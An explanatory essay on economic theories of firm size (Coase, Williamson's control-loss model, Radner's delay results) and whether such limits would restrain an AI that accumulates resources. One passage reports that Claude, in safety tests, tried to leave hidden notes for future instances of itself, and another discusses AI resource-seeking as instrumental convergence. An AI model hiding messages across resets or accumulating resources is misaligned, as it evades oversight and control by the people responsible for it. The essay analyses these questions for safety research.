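# Limits on firm size and whether they would limit an AI that controls large resources

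## What do limits on firm size have to do with an AI's holdings?

A firm is an organization in which people work under direction instead of bargaining with one another over each task. Economists have asked since at least the 1930s why firms stop growing, and many of their answers concern management. In a large company, orders lose some of their meaning as they are passed down, managers have limited time, decisions come late, and head office never learns much of what people on the spot know. Economists call the result diseconomies of scale, meaning that cost per unit of output rises, or output per worker falls, as an organization grows.

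If these costs come from handling information, rather than from something specific to companies, they might also apply to an artificial intelligence (AI) that controls money, factories or computers on a large scale. The AI would then have a reason to stop acquiring more resources at some point, which would weaken a common argument that capable AI systems will tend to accumulate resources whatever their goals.

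### Why one firm does not produce everything

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms have managers if prices can move labor and materials to their best use, as the economics textbooks of the day said. A worker who moves from one department to another usually does so because a manager ordered it, not because a price changed.

Coase's answer was that using the market has costs. A buyer has to discover the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A long-term contract avoids some of this work, but buyers can't specify years ahead exactly what they will want done. Employment avoids this problem because the worker agrees, for a wage, to follow directions within certain limits, and the employer fills in the details later. Economists now use the term "transaction costs" for the costs of finding trading partners, agreeing on terms and enforcing them.

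Coase asked why, if organizing work inside a firm saves transaction costs, one big firm does not carry on all production. He answered that a firm grows until organizing one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying out that transaction on the open market, or as much as another firm would spend on organizing it. If c(n) is the cost of organizing the nth transaction inside the firm and m is the cost of using the market, the firm stops growing at the size n* where c(n*) = m.

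Such a point exists only if c(n) rises far enough. Coase thought it might, because organizing gets more expensive as a firm takes on more transactions, and the person in charge makes more mistakes in allocating resources. He added that a large firm may have to pay more for some inputs, since their suppliers may prefer small firms for reasons other than price. He expected the costs of organizing and the losses from mistakes to grow when transactions are farther apart, more varied, or subject to prices that are more likely to change.

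Coase also considered that some transactions may always be cheaper on the market. This would explain why markets survive, but not why there are many firms, because a single firm could still organize everything else. To explain that, he needed something that gets worse as a firm grows.

The cost of using the market can also change. The economist David Friedman observes in *Postscript to Coase* that the costs of hierarchy rise with the number of people in it, while the costs of trading fall as the number of alternative buyers and sellers grows. It seems to follow that an owner who absorbs most of a market makes the rest of it more expensive to use, which raises the size at which further growth stops being worthwhile.

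Williamson (1988), in *The Logic of Economic Organization*, called the origin of Coase's condition a tautology, and cited the complaint that "almost anything can be rationalized by invoking suitably specified transaction costs". Whenever a firm stops growing, one can say that its internal costs must have caught up with the market's. Canbäck (1997), in *Limits of Firm Size*, similarly reasons from the outcome, arguing that without disadvantages of size, industries would concentrate until one firm remained, and they have not. This is decent evidence that something limits firm size, but it does not identify what. Canbäck's survey of the literature concluded that the disadvantages are significant and that nobody had yet measured them coherently.

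### The input that does not grow with the rest

Coase referred his readers to two 1934 articles, by Nicholas Kaldor and Austin Robinson, for the reasons behind rising costs. Both economists were trying to explain why costs rise even though a firm that doubles its workers, machines and buildings should at least double its output, because it can run a second copy of the old plant. The obstacle must therefore be something the firm cannot double.

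Kaldor proposed the ability to coordinate as the limiting factor. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (Van Zandt and Radner, 1999) quotes his argument that coordination means weighing each decision against all the others made or likely to be made, and that a decision "must therefore pass through a single brain". A firm can hire a second coordinator, but then somebody has to reconcile the two coordinators' decisions. Kaldor also pointed out that coordination is a task only where conditions change, because in a static world a plan would need no further attention once it was made.

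Robinson had reached a similar position in a 1931 book. In *Theories of the Firm in England Before Coase*, Cristiano (2015) recounts that Robinson saw no upper limit to the technical efficiency of large plants but thought that management imposed one. Philip Sargant Florence disagreed. He argued that the manager of a big business was itself an organization, which could specialize and expand as a factory does, and he saw no limit to the gains from scale. The two men debated this in the *Economic Journal* in 1934. Cristiano finds the debate rather sterile, but it concerned the question that matters most for AI, which is whether the coordinator is one mind of fixed size or something that can grow.

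Robinson's side relied on facts about people. Arnold Plant, who had taught Coase, wrote in 1937 that faster contact within a firm would not endlessly increase the response of the "still only human" organism trying to direct the firm from the center. Economists later used the term "bounded rationality" for the limits on how much information a decision-maker can take in and process in the time available. Williamson distinguishes this from irrationality, since people with bounded rationality try to choose well but have limited knowledge, foresight and time.

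Van Zandt and Radner built a model in which the administrative staff can grow with the firm and share the work of processing information. In some versions the firm still reaches a size limit, because combining the staff's results takes time and the information becomes outdated. In other versions there is no limit. Firm size can therefore be limited even without Kaldor's single brain, but only under some conditions.

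### From firms to AI systems

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes AI agents as systems that take a general instruction and then form and carry out complex plans on their own, including plans that involve buying, selling and contracting. One instruction quoted in the paper is to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. An agent that did this repeatedly would soon have holdings large enough to need managing.

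Such an agent could be in many places at once. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model responds to its input. An operator can run the same weights on many machines, and each running instance is a copy. A copy's context is the text and working state available to it, including its instructions, the documents it has opened and the results of its work so far. Copies share weights, but each has its own context, so if one copy spends an hour on a shipyard's accounts, the others don't have that information until it reports to them. Hadfield and Koh mention that during safety tests Claude, a model made by Anthropic, anticipated that its memory would be wiped and tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself. A future instance would have had the same weights, but without the notes it would not have had the information they contained.

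Writers on AI safety argue that a capable AI would tend to acquire resources, because money, energy, computing power and raw materials help with almost any aim, from curing a disease to winning at chess. An AI that plans well will notice this and tend to gather resources even if nobody made it want them. These writers call the pattern instrumental convergence. It interests them partly because developers do not know precisely what their systems are aiming at, as Hadfield and Koh also point out, and an argument that covers most goals still applies when the goal is unknown.

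An objection to this comes from the economics of the firm. Here, "holdings" means everything an agent owns or controls, including assets it doesn't actively run.

1. Holdings must be managed if they are to be of use.
2. Management uses information processing, of which any agent has a limited amount.
3. The cost of management rises faster than the holdings themselves.
4. Therefore, beyond some size, more holdings are not worth having.

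The conclusion follows only if the third premise means that the cost of managing an extra unit of holdings eventually exceeds the benefit. Suppose each extra unit is worth v to the AI, and managing R units costs C(R) in total. The AI gains from acquiring more as long as the cost of managing one more unit, C′(R), is below v, so it stops at the size R* where C′(R*) = v. But total cost can rise faster than holdings without C′(R) ever reaching v. For example, if a unit is worth 10 and the cost of managing another rises from 1 toward 3 without passing it, the average cost keeps rising, but the AI always gains from acquiring more.

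Even then, the limit gives the AI a reason for restraint only if R* is smaller than the total resources within its reach. If C(R) = kR², then R* = v/(2k), so an AI with a tenth of the k would stop at ten times the size.

The first premise depends on whether a limit on firm size also limits how much one owner can hold, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. Van Zandt and Radner remark that overlapping groups of shareholders own many public corporations without merging them into one firm. Canbäck notes that what counts as a firm is ambiguous, because if ownership defines the firm, a holding company is a single firm even when it has no control over its operating units. Canbäck also concluded that the binding limit was the number of employees a firm can manage effectively, which had stayed remarkably stable while companies' assets grew.

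The second premise depends on how limited attention, delay and scattered knowledge constrain human managers, and on which of those constraints copies of one AI would escape. The third depends on several facts: whether control decays as a hierarchy adds layers, whether size makes real firms less efficient, how much overhead coordination adds for teams of AI agents today, and whether copies of one model actually pursue the same goal. Where R* would lie depends partly on whether easier coordination makes firms larger or smaller. If all three premises hold for companies, whether they apply to an AI still depends on how far the comparison between the two holds.

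### Four sources of cost

Writers on firm size often group all managerial costs together as bureaucracy. For the AI case, at least four of these costs need to be treated separately, because a change that removes one may not affect the others. Suppose the owner of a hundred warehouses expects demand to fall and orders all of them to cut their stock.

The most familiar trouble is that aims diverge. A warehouse manager whose bonus depends on never running out of stock keeps extra and reports less than the warehouse holds. Losses like these, which arise when someone acts for another but has different aims and can't be fully observed, are called a principal-agent problem. AI development has a similar problem. Hadfield and Koh compare an AI's designer to a principal whose contract with the agent is unavoidably incomplete, because no designer can specify a reward that covers every case.

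Distorted messages do damage even when subordinates are loyal. The order to cut stock passes through a regional office, which takes it to mean slow-selling stock, and then through a site office, which takes it to mean stock more than a year old. Control loss is the part of a superior's intention that is lost as orders pass down, whether subordinates distort it or ignore it. Williamson based a mathematical model of the firm on control loss in 1967.

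Limited attention and the delays it causes also limit firm size. The owner cannot read a hundred stock reports in a morning. A manager's span of control is the number of subordinates or units they directly supervise, and widening it leaves less time for each. Adding staff to summarize the reports relieves the owner, but the summary takes three weeks, and demand has changed by then. Van Zandt, in *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, finds that the best hierarchies become smaller as their environment changes faster and larger as managers process information faster.

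Finally, some knowledge cannot be moved. For example, a foreman at one site might notice that the largest local customer is quietly packing up. Nobody has asked about this, no form has a place to report it, and the information will be worthless next month. Such local knowledge concerns particular circumstances and is held by the person on the spot. It is often unwritten and quickly goes out of date. Friedrich Hayek based his case against central planning on this kind of knowledge.

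Economists disagree about how much of the penalty for size would remain without the first of these. Williamson held that contractual problems vanish if people either have unbounded rationality or are not inclined to pursue their own interest with guile. Canbäck takes four disadvantages of size from Williamson's earlier work. Three of them (insulated executives, alienated employees and weak incentives) are largely matters of motive, and the exception is distorted communication. On this reading, an organization whose members all want the same thing would escape most of the penalty for being large.

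Contracts are only one source of problems in a big organization. *A Theory of Hierarchies Based on Limited Managerial Attention*, by Geanakoplos and Milgrom, leaves out conflicting objectives and studies how to coordinate the decisions of several managers who are each imperfectly informed. Van Zandt and Radner assume that nobody has a private agenda, that sending information costs nothing, and that no one starts out with private knowledge. Even then, in some of their cases, the time people take to process the information they receive is enough to limit the size of the firm.

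## How does loss of control limit the size of a hierarchy?

An owner who can supervise only a few people has to add layers of managers to grow the firm, and each layer can lose part of what the owner intended. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) derived a formula for the best number of layers, assuming that every layer loses the same share. Later economists have mostly argued about that assumption, because the limit on size depends on it.

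### Williamson's model

The idea of a steady loss came from psychology. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes Williamson's account of experiments in which Frederic Bartlett had people pass a story or a drawing along a chain, each working from the previous person's version. After eighteen people had redrawn an owl, it was recognizably a cat. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few steps, and opinions turned into their opposites, yet the participants often believed they had left out only details.

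Williamson argued that reports lose accuracy on the way up a firm, so the top executive decides with worse information, and that the resulting orders lose accuracy on the way down. Executives also lose detail as the firm grows, since those who were already fully occupied can learn about new units only by learning less about the old ones.

The model has n layers, with one owner at the top. Everyone above the bottom layer supervises s people, so layer i contains s^(i−1) people, and the bottom layer, which does all the production, contains s^(n−1). The compliance rate ᾱ is the fraction of a superior's intention that survives each layer. An order has to cross n − 1 links to reach the workers, so a fraction ᾱ^(n−1) of it arrives. If a worker who fully carries out the owner's intention makes one unit, total output is

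Q = s^(n−1) × ᾱ^(n−1) = (ᾱs)^(n−1)

Production workers earn w0, and people in every other layer earn β times as much as those just below them, with β greater than 1 but smaller than s. Adding up all the layers gives a wage bill of w0(s^n − β^n)/(s − β). In a tall hierarchy β^n is tiny next to s^n, so the wage bill is close to w0·s^n/(s − β). Each unit of output sells for P and uses up r in materials and other non-wage costs. Profit is then

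π(n) = (P − r)(ᾱs)^(n−1) − w0·s^n/(s − β)

Profit is highest where making the hierarchy slightly taller adds as much to the wage bill as it does to revenue net of materials:

(P − r)(ᾱs)^(n−1) × ln(ᾱs) = w0·s^n × ln s/(s − β)

Dividing both sides by (P − r)·s^(n−1)·ln(ᾱs) leaves

ᾱ^(n−1) = [w0/(P − r)] × [s/(s − β)] × [ln s/ln(ᾱs)]

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives the best number of layers:

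n* = 1 + [ln(w0/(P − r)) + ln(s/(s − β)) + ln(ln s/ln(ᾱs))]/ln ᾱ

*Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee 2009) gives the same formula with r already subtracted from the price. The formula makes sense only if ᾱs is greater than 1, because otherwise an extra layer of people would reduce output.

Suppose each manager supervises seven people (s = 7), pay rises by half with each layer (β = 1.5), and a unit of output brings in three times a production worker's wage after materials (w0/(P − r) = 1/3). If 90% of an intention survives each layer, the most profitable number of layers, n*, is about 8.6. A firm has to choose a whole number. With eight layers, it has 823,543 production workers and a profit equal to about 133,500 production wages. A ninth layer increases the number of production workers to 5.8 million, but profit falls to about 107,700 wages. A tenth produces a loss of about 4.5 million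 wages.

These figures are realistic in size. Canbäck, Samouel and Price observed in *Strategy and Structure in Interaction* that no US business had more than ten levels or more than a million full-time employees. Williamson applied the model to data on 500 of the largest US firms and found that the best number of layers was between four and seven. With the other values from the example, that range corresponds to compliance rates between about 0.79 and 0.88.

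### Why small gains in fidelity move the limit so far

The example changes dramatically when ᾱ gets closer to 1.

| Compliance rate | Best number of layers | Share of the owner's intention that reaches workers | Production workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.6 | 45% | 2.7 million |
| 0.95 | 17.2 | 44% | 49 trillion |
| 0.99 | 85.8 | 43% | more than 10^71 |

The firm stops growing at nearly the same point each time, when a little under half of the owner's intention still reaches the workers. Wages, prices and the span of control largely determine that share, and the compliance rate determines how many layers it takes to reach it. In this example the number of links, n* − 1, is roughly 0.86/(1 − ᾱ) when ᾱ is close to 1, so halving the loss per layer doubles it. Doubling the links squares the number of workers.

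The limit is also so sensitive because the diseconomy of scale is mild. If N is the number of production workers, output in the model equals N^(1−δ), where δ = −ln ᾱ/ln s. At a compliance rate of 0.90, δ is about 0.054, and a firm that doubles its workforce gets 93% more output instead of 100% more. At 0.99 it gets 99.3% more. The output each additional worker adds keeps falling and is eventually worth less than the cost of employing that worker and their share of the managers, but this takes many doublings, so a slightly slower decline lets the firm grow far larger first.

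For practical purposes, the limit disappears well before ᾱ reaches 1. When ᾱ is about 0.93, the optimal firm in the example would employ several billion people. A real firm would run out of customers long before that, but in the model P stays the same however much the firm sells.

In Williamson's model, only loss of control limits a firm's size, so there is no limit at ᾱ = 1, where no control is lost. Each production worker, together with a share of the managers above them, then costs s/(s − β) = 1.27 production wages and brings in 3, whether the firm has a hundred workers or a billion. Managers' pay can't stop growth by itself, because each layer is much smaller than the one below it. Goubko and Mishin note in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms* that Martin Beckmann proved a version of this in 1960. He showed that if managers' wages are the only administrative cost, that cost rises roughly in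 proportion to the size of the firm.

A firm could try to avoid extra layers by giving each manager more people to supervise. Williamson allowed for this in an extended version of his model, where ᾱ falls as the span s widens because each subordinate gets less of the manager's time. He used the function ᾱ = exp(−ks²) and found that larger firms have more layers and narrower spans. Mookherjee suspects that this pattern depends on that choice of function.

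### Does every layer have to lose something?

Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that errors grow only in proportion to the length of the chain, rather than multiplying, and that effective monitoring can keep them in check, in which case an organization could grow forever without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this. If 90% of an instruction reaches a middle manager intact and 95% of that reaches the worker, 85.5% has survived, and there is no reason to expect the garbled part to correct itself.

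That reply is right for a chain like Bartlett's, where each person sees only the previous version. If a worker can read the owner's original text, the number of layers in between no longer matters for that order. The worker may still misread it, but that is one error instead of eight. Firms can't run on such orders alone, since an owner has no time to write detailed instructions for a million people. Somebody in between has to turn "cut stock" into a list of things to remove from a particular shelf, which creates the intermediate versions.

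Williamson took ᾱ as given. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, tried to derive control loss from the behavior of employees who would rather not work. In their model, each employee chooses what fraction of the week to work. Supervisors divide their time equally among their subordinates, and the more time they spend on each one, the more likely they are to learn how much that person worked. Employees receive a full week's wage unless their supervisor catches them shirking, in which case they lose pay for the time they missed.

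In this model, an owner who supervises everyone personally soon reaches a limit, because as the number of workers rises, the chance of catching any one of them shirking falls toward zero, and so does their effort. The owner can instead hire supervisors. Supervisors also prefer not to work, but the owner can get the same effort from them as from workers by overseeing the same number of people, paying the same wage and keeping the same chance of a check. The supervisors can then get that effort from the people below them.

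Mookherjee gives the proof. Let π₁ be the most an owner can earn by supervising workers directly, and let P now stand for what one person produces in a full week. Each new supervisor's group is a copy of the one-layer firm and earns π₁, while the firm loses at most P because that person supervises instead of producing. Each new group therefore adds to profit as long as π₁ is greater than P, meaning that the owner earns more by hiring workers than by working alone. The firm can then keep adding layers, and its profit has no upper bound.

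Calvo and Wellisz found that loss of control may limit a firm's size if employees know when a supervisor will check on them. Suppose people work only while someone is watching, and the owner has 40 hours a week to watch the supervisors. The supervisors then work 40 hours between them, so they can get only 40 hours of work out of everyone below them, even if that is a thousand people. With surprise checks, a supervisor who looks in on each person for an hour can keep all of them working all week, so each layer multiplies the owner's time.

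The result is fairly robust. Mookherjee describes later versions of the model in which nobody can observe supervisors' effort directly, so the firm judges them by their workers' output or by comparing reports from supervisors whose areas overlap. Under plausible conditions, these firms have no size limit either. But the original model assumes that supervisors report honestly and that their only job is to make other people work.

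### When managers' own work matters

A careless regional manager can spoil the output of everyone in the region, however hard they work. *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy* (Qian, 1994) combines this feature of Williamson's model with the incentives in Calvo and Wellisz's. Output depends on the number of workers multiplied by the effort at every layer, so a chain of five people who each give 90% effort delivers 59% of what it would at full effort. In Qian's model, the firm chooses effort, wages, spans of control and the number of layers together, whereas Williamson fixed most of them in advance.

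Economists disagree about whether the firm in Qian's model has a size limit. Mookherjee says the answer depends on which levels of effort people can choose. If they can only work fully or not at all, the firm pays everyone to work fully, nothing is lost between layers, and there is no limit. If they can choose any level of effort but the firm can't afford to pay for perfect effort, he reasons that every layer loses something, the losses multiply, and revenue shrinks toward zero as layers are added. He objects that this limit rests on an unexplained assumption, since the model does not specify what managers do besides supervising. Goubko and Mishin instead read Qian as proving that profit keeps rising with size, and therefore that control loss can't stop a firm from growing.

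How much control a tall hierarchy loses depends largely on whether the loss per layer shrinks toward the top. If every layer loses 10%, almost nothing gets through a very tall hierarchy. But if the bottom link loses 10%, the next one up 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, at least 81% gets through no matter how many layers there are. A firm has good reason to keep losses smaller near the top. It has only one chief executive, whose mistakes affect everybody, so even very expensive effort from that person costs little compared with what it protects.

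Qian finds that effort and pay are highest at the top of the best hierarchy. As the hierarchy expands, top managers work harder and earn more, while workers do less and earn less. Output per worker can therefore fall as the firm grows, which would be a diseconomy of scale, but this needn't ever make growth unprofitable.

In Goubko and Mishin's own model, a firm has a size limit if control loss gets worse toward the top, and may have none if it gets better. The same parameters determine how managers' pay rises with the number of people under them. Pay is proportional to that number raised to some power, and a power above 1 goes with a size limit. Goubko and Mishin cite measurements of this power between 0.2 and 0.4, which means that a manager with ten times as many people earns roughly 1.6 to 2.5 times as much. Taken at face value, these measurements imply that control loss need not stop real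 firms from growing, although Goubko and Mishin caution that the parameters need better measurement.

### Communication that gets worse over time

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn think this line of work was wrong to equate control with effort. An employee can put full effort into the wrong task all week and produce very little for the owner. They also argue that Camacho and White (1981), in *Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, refuted Calvo and Wellisz mathematically, though Mookherjee still treated Calvo and Wellisz's result as sound in 2009.

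In their own work, they return to messages and study how ᾱ changes over time. They simulated one boss and one subordinate, both honest, in an environment that never changes. The boss needs good information to give good orders, but getting it requires asking good questions, which depends on what the boss already knows. In eight of ten runs, each covering 100 periods, control collapsed suddenly and permanently, at unpredictable times. Control also collapsed in the other two when the simulation ran for longer. They conclude that every organization will eventually become uncontrollable, meaning that the boss knows too little even to find out what has gone wrong.

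The part of their published program that produces the collapse comes down to one line:

x(next) = (1 − g) × x^d + h, up to a maximum of 1

Here x is the quality of the boss's information, g is a small random error, and h is useful information that arrives without the boss asking for it. The exponent d determines how much a poor question damages the answer. They first used a linear relationship (d = 1), and control went up and down but never collapsed. They considered this unrealistic and set d to 1.2, citing experiments in which people distort a message more when it makes less sense to them.

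That change makes errors compound. If x is 5% short of perfect, raising it to the power 1.2 leaves it 6% short before any new error occurs. The program sets g at no more than 0.02 and h at 0.003, so h can repair a shortfall of up to about 1.5%. One bad error, or a few moderate ones in a row, will eventually push x past that point, after which the shortfall grows even without new errors.

The experiments support an exponent above 1, but they don't establish that it is 1.2, or that it applies to a company's monthly reports. Collapse is also inevitable only if h is small. If h were 0.02, the extra independent information would offset even the largest error in the round in which it occurred, and the program would never produce a collapse. So van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's own program doesn't support their argument that cross-checks and better technology can only postpone collapse.

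The simulation is also about how long control lasts, and it covers only one link in a hierarchy. It is relevant to a hierarchy's size only because a taller one has more links that can fail.

### Distorted messages and unwilling subordinates

The compliance rate reflects losses from both misunderstanding and unwillingness. Williamson stated that control loss occurs even among loyal subordinates, and that conflicting aims would add to it.

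McAfee and McMillan (1990), in *Organizational diseconomies of scale*, studied employees' unwillingness to act in the employer's interest, separately from any misunderstanding. An employee who knows something the employer doesn't, such as how easy a job really is, can profit from keeping it quiet. The employer can win back some of that gain by paying less than the full value of extra work, but then the employee does too little of it. In their model, the resulting waste varies with the length of the hierarchy and limits the size of the firm.

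Subordinates and supervisors can also collude against the owner. Mookherjee describes an example by Datta in which auditors catch collusion when reports from neighboring layers contradict each other. In that example, contradictions become less likely as the firm grows, so collusion gets harder to catch and limits the firm's size. Calvo and Wellisz's argument leaves out collusion, since it assumes that supervisors never take bribes.

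In real organizations it can be hard to tell whether control was lost because information was garbled innocently or because someone withheld it. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn illustrate uncontrollability with a United Nations soil survey that one of them came across in Sierra Leone in the 1980s. The local government had failed to provide transport, so the experts ran out of work after a few months at their desks, and they were still there two or three years later. Planning and budgets were probably in perfect order, and nobody at the top knew that the project was producing nothing. But by their own account somebody had decided not to tell a superior, which is a failure of motive, unlike the innocent garbling in their simulation.

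Unwillingness and misunderstanding need different remedies. Surprise checks, bonuses and better pay make people more willing to follow an order, but do little for someone who has misunderstood it. Repeating the order, putting it in writing or letting people consult the original reduces misunderstanding. Better information technology may help with both problems. In *Generalizing incentives and loss of control in an optimal hierarchy*, Meagher extended the incentive models to include information technology and predicted that improvements in it lead to larger hierarchies, as they apparently did when the modern corporation emerged.

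We can use Williamson's formula to estimate how many more layers a hierarchy could have if one kind of loss were removed. ᾱ is the share of an order that a subordinate understands correctly, multiplied by the share of what they understand that they carry out. If both shares are 0.95, ᾱ is about 0.90, and the best number of layers in the earlier example is 8.8. If subordinates were willing to carry out everything they understood, ᾱ would rise to 0.95 and the best number of layers to 17.2. Perfect understanding would have the same effect.

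The two gains differ much more when one loss is much larger than the other. With f = 0.99 and c = 0.91, most of the loss comes from unwillingness, so perfect understanding raises the best number of layers only from 8.7 to 9.6, while perfect willingness raises it to 85.8. If the two values were reversed, most of the loss would come from misunderstanding, and an organization whose members all wanted the same thing, as copies of one AI might, would still do best with fewer than ten layers.

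## How do limited attention and delay limit a firm?

Limited attention and delay can constrain a firm even if every subordinate understands each order perfectly and carries it out. Some economists study how much one manager can run, and others study how long a whole staff takes to turn reports into a decision.

### How much one manager can run

Economists used to assume that each firm had a U-shaped cost curve and would produce at the curve's lowest point, as Garicano (2023) recalls in a thread on the economist Robert Lucas. Garicano considers this reasonable for plants but not for firms. If all the firms in an industry had the same curve, they would also be the same size, which they aren't.

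Lucas (1978), in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, explained unequal firms by unequal managers. In his model, a manager with talent x who directs n workers and k units of capital produces

y = x × g(f(n, k))

The function f describes ordinary production, in which twice the workers and capital yield twice the output. The function g reduces this, because each addition to what a manager runs adds less than the one before. If we leave out capital and let g be a simple power, output is x·n^γ, with γ between 0 and 1. A manager who pays a wage w hires until one more worker would add only w to output, which gives a firm of size

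n* = (γx/w)^(1/(1−γ))

With γ = 0.8, the exponent is 5, so a manager who is 10% more talented than another employs 61% more people, and one who is twice as talented employs 32 times as many. People work for someone else if their profit as a manager would be less than the wage.

Lucas's model has no separate cost of communication, so if better communication made large firms easier to run, it would appear as a higher γ. At γ = 0.9, a manager with twice the talent of another employs 1,024 times as many people, and at γ = 1 there is no limit on firm size. Better knowledge would instead raise x, the manager's talent. At γ = 0.8, doubling one manager's talent makes that manager's firm 32 times as large, but doubling everyone's talent also doubles wages and leaves every firm the same size.

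Lucas also predicted that firms would get larger as a country gets richer, if capital is a poor substitute for labor. Wages then rise faster than managers' profits, so the least talented managers become employees and the rest run larger firms. He tested the model's predictions about average firm size on US data.

### Passing hard problems upward

Lucas assumed that a manager's returns diminish. Garicano offered a reason in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), where managers run out of time to answer questions. Workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to a manager, who has learned to solve rarer ones. Learning takes time and effort, so it would be wasteful to teach every worker to solve a problem that comes up once a year. But each question takes up some of the manager's time, even if the manager doesn't know the answer.

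Suppose each worker meets one problem per period and can solve those up to difficulty z, which make up a share F(z) of all problems. If a question takes up a fraction h of the manager's period, a manager with n workers is fully occupied when h·n·(1 − F(z)) = 1. The span of control is therefore

n = 1/[h(1 − F(z))]

The firm can let each manager supervise more workers by making questions quicker to answer or by teaching workers more, so that they ask fewer. The best choice depends on the cost of communicating compared with the cost of learning.

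For example, suppose that a solved problem is worth 1, that the share of problems harder than z is e^(−z), and that learning costs 0.1 per unit of difficulty. Each question takes the manager a fifth of a period. The firm chooses what its workers and manager learn so that output per person, minus learning costs, is as high as possible.

| | Workers per manager | Share of problems workers pass up |
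|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 13 | 39% |
| Questions take half the time | 14 | 70% |
| Learning costs half as much | 23 | 22% |

Both changes widen the manager's span. Easier communication leads workers to learn less and leave more to the manager, whereas easier access to knowledge lets them handle more themselves, and the manager can then look after many more of them. In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a survey of later work on such models, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report that the evidence, though still limited, has confirmed many of the models' main predictions.

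This explains why a manager has 13 subordinates and not 1,000, but it doesn't limit the size of the firm. A manager can explain how to fix a jammed machine without knowing what other workers have asked that day, so a firm with twice the workers can have twice the managers. But Kaldor's argument about the single brain concerned decisions that depend on one another. To set a firm's total output, somebody must combine the figures from every sales office, and a second manager only helps if the two can combine their results.

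### How long it takes to add up the reports

Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treated managers as processors with limited capacity and asked how fast a group of them could add up a set of numbers. In the simplest version, each processor can read one number per step and add it to a running total. Sending a total to another processor takes no time, but the recipient needs a step to read it.

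Cukrowski (1995), in *An Economic Analysis of Numerical Data Processing in the Firm*, illustrates the fastest method with 40 numbers and 8 processors. Each processor first adds up five numbers, which takes five steps. In the sixth step, four of the processors add the other four's totals to their own, which leaves four totals. The seventh step leaves two totals and the eighth leaves one. A single processor would need 40 steps.

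For N numbers and P processors, with N at least as large as P, the shortest possible delay is

D = ⌊N/P⌋ + ⌈log₂(P + N mod P)⌉

The brackets mean rounding down and rounding up, and N mod P is what is left over when N is divided by P. After the first ⌊N/P⌋ steps, there are P running totals and N mod P unread numbers. Each later step can at best halve how many figures remain, so the number of steps needed is the logarithm to base 2, rounded up. With 10,000 reports, the formula gives:

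| Processors | Steps spent reading reports | Steps spent combining totals | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 7 | 107 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 14 | 15 |

Adding N numbers takes at least 1 + log₂ N steps, however many processors there are. Radner (1996), in *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm*, calls this the iron law of delay. In one example, the first hundred processors remove almost 99% of the delay, but going from 5,000 to 10,000 removes none. The same minimum applies to other operations that can be done in any grouping, such as finding the largest of N numbers. Radner describes the broader claim, that delay always grows without limit as a problem gets larger, as a folk theorem of computer science rather than a general mathematical result.

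The logarithm grows very slowly, though. A million reports take at least 21 steps and a billion take 31, so a firm with a billion reports needs only about twice as long as the one in the table, which has 100,000 times fewer. If each step takes a day of reading, the delay is a month instead of two weeks. If each step takes a second, the difference hardly matters. Cukrowski notes that the delay is proportional to the time each operation takes, so a processor ten times as fast cuts the whole delay to a tenth, including the part that extra staff can't reduce.

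Reaching this minimum requires a tall hierarchy. *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I* (Schulte and Grüner, 2003) compares it with a flat one, in which assistants read the reports and one boss reads all their summaries. With 10,000 reports and 100 assistants, the assistants take 100 steps and the boss takes another 100. No other number of assistants is faster, because more assistants would give the boss more summaries to read, and fewer would each have more reports to read. The fastest hierarchy with the same 101 people takes 106 steps. For a million reports, the best flat hierarchy takes 2,000 steps, while a tall one with enough staff takes 21.

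Layers of management may lose some of the owner's intention as it is passed down, but they spare the boss from reading everything and can make the final choice more accurate. Schulte and Grüner model managers who look for the best of many projects by comparing two at a time and sometimes pick the wrong one. If they err 1% of the time, the formula implies that one manager working through 12,800 projects finds the best less than 1% of the time, while 128 managers in the fastest hierarchy find it about 59% of the time. The hierarchy does better because no project goes through more than 106 comparisons, whereas a good project that the lone manager reads early has to survive thousands.

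Many management tasks are harder to divide than addition. Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, who compare language models to computer processors, draw on Amdahl's law, a rule about work that has to be done in sequence. If a fraction f of a job can be split among p processors, the job gets done faster by a factor of

S = 1/[(1 − f) + f/p]

If 80% of a job can be split among processors, four processors finish it 2.5 times as fast as one, and no number of processors can finish it more than five times as fast. So if one person spends a fifth of a planning job thinking through the final plan, a larger staff can never cut the time by more than 80%, but a faster planner could. Lin and colleagues apply the same kind of formula to teams of AI agents, but they offer it as a rule of thumb that nobody has yet validated.

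### When information gets old

Delay harms a firm because conditions change while its staff work. In Radner's 1993 model, the staff add up numbers that all arrive at once. Van Zandt and Radner put the same kind of staff in a firm that must predict its total demand every period, while demand at each of its n sales offices keeps changing.

They derive a limit on how much recent information any one decision can use. If each operation combines at most k inputs and takes δ units of time, a decision can depend on at most k^⌊d/δ⌋ observations from the last d units, however many staff the firm has. With two inputs per operation and operations that each take a day, the limit is 2^7 = 128 observations from the past week. Doubling the speed, so that each operation takes half a day, squares the limit to 2^14 = 16,384.

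The limit exists because the firm makes one decision for all its parts. Van Zandt and Radner give the example of n firms that each choose the better of two projects. With enough staff, they can all decide in one period, however large n is. If they merge, the new firm needs more than log₂ n periods to choose the best n of the 2n projects, because someone has to compare projects from different parts of the firm.

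If a firm tried to avoid the problem by copying the methods of several small firms, as it can copy their factories, each division would produce its own forecast, and combining the forecasts would take more time. If nobody combined them, the divisions would in effect be separate firms.

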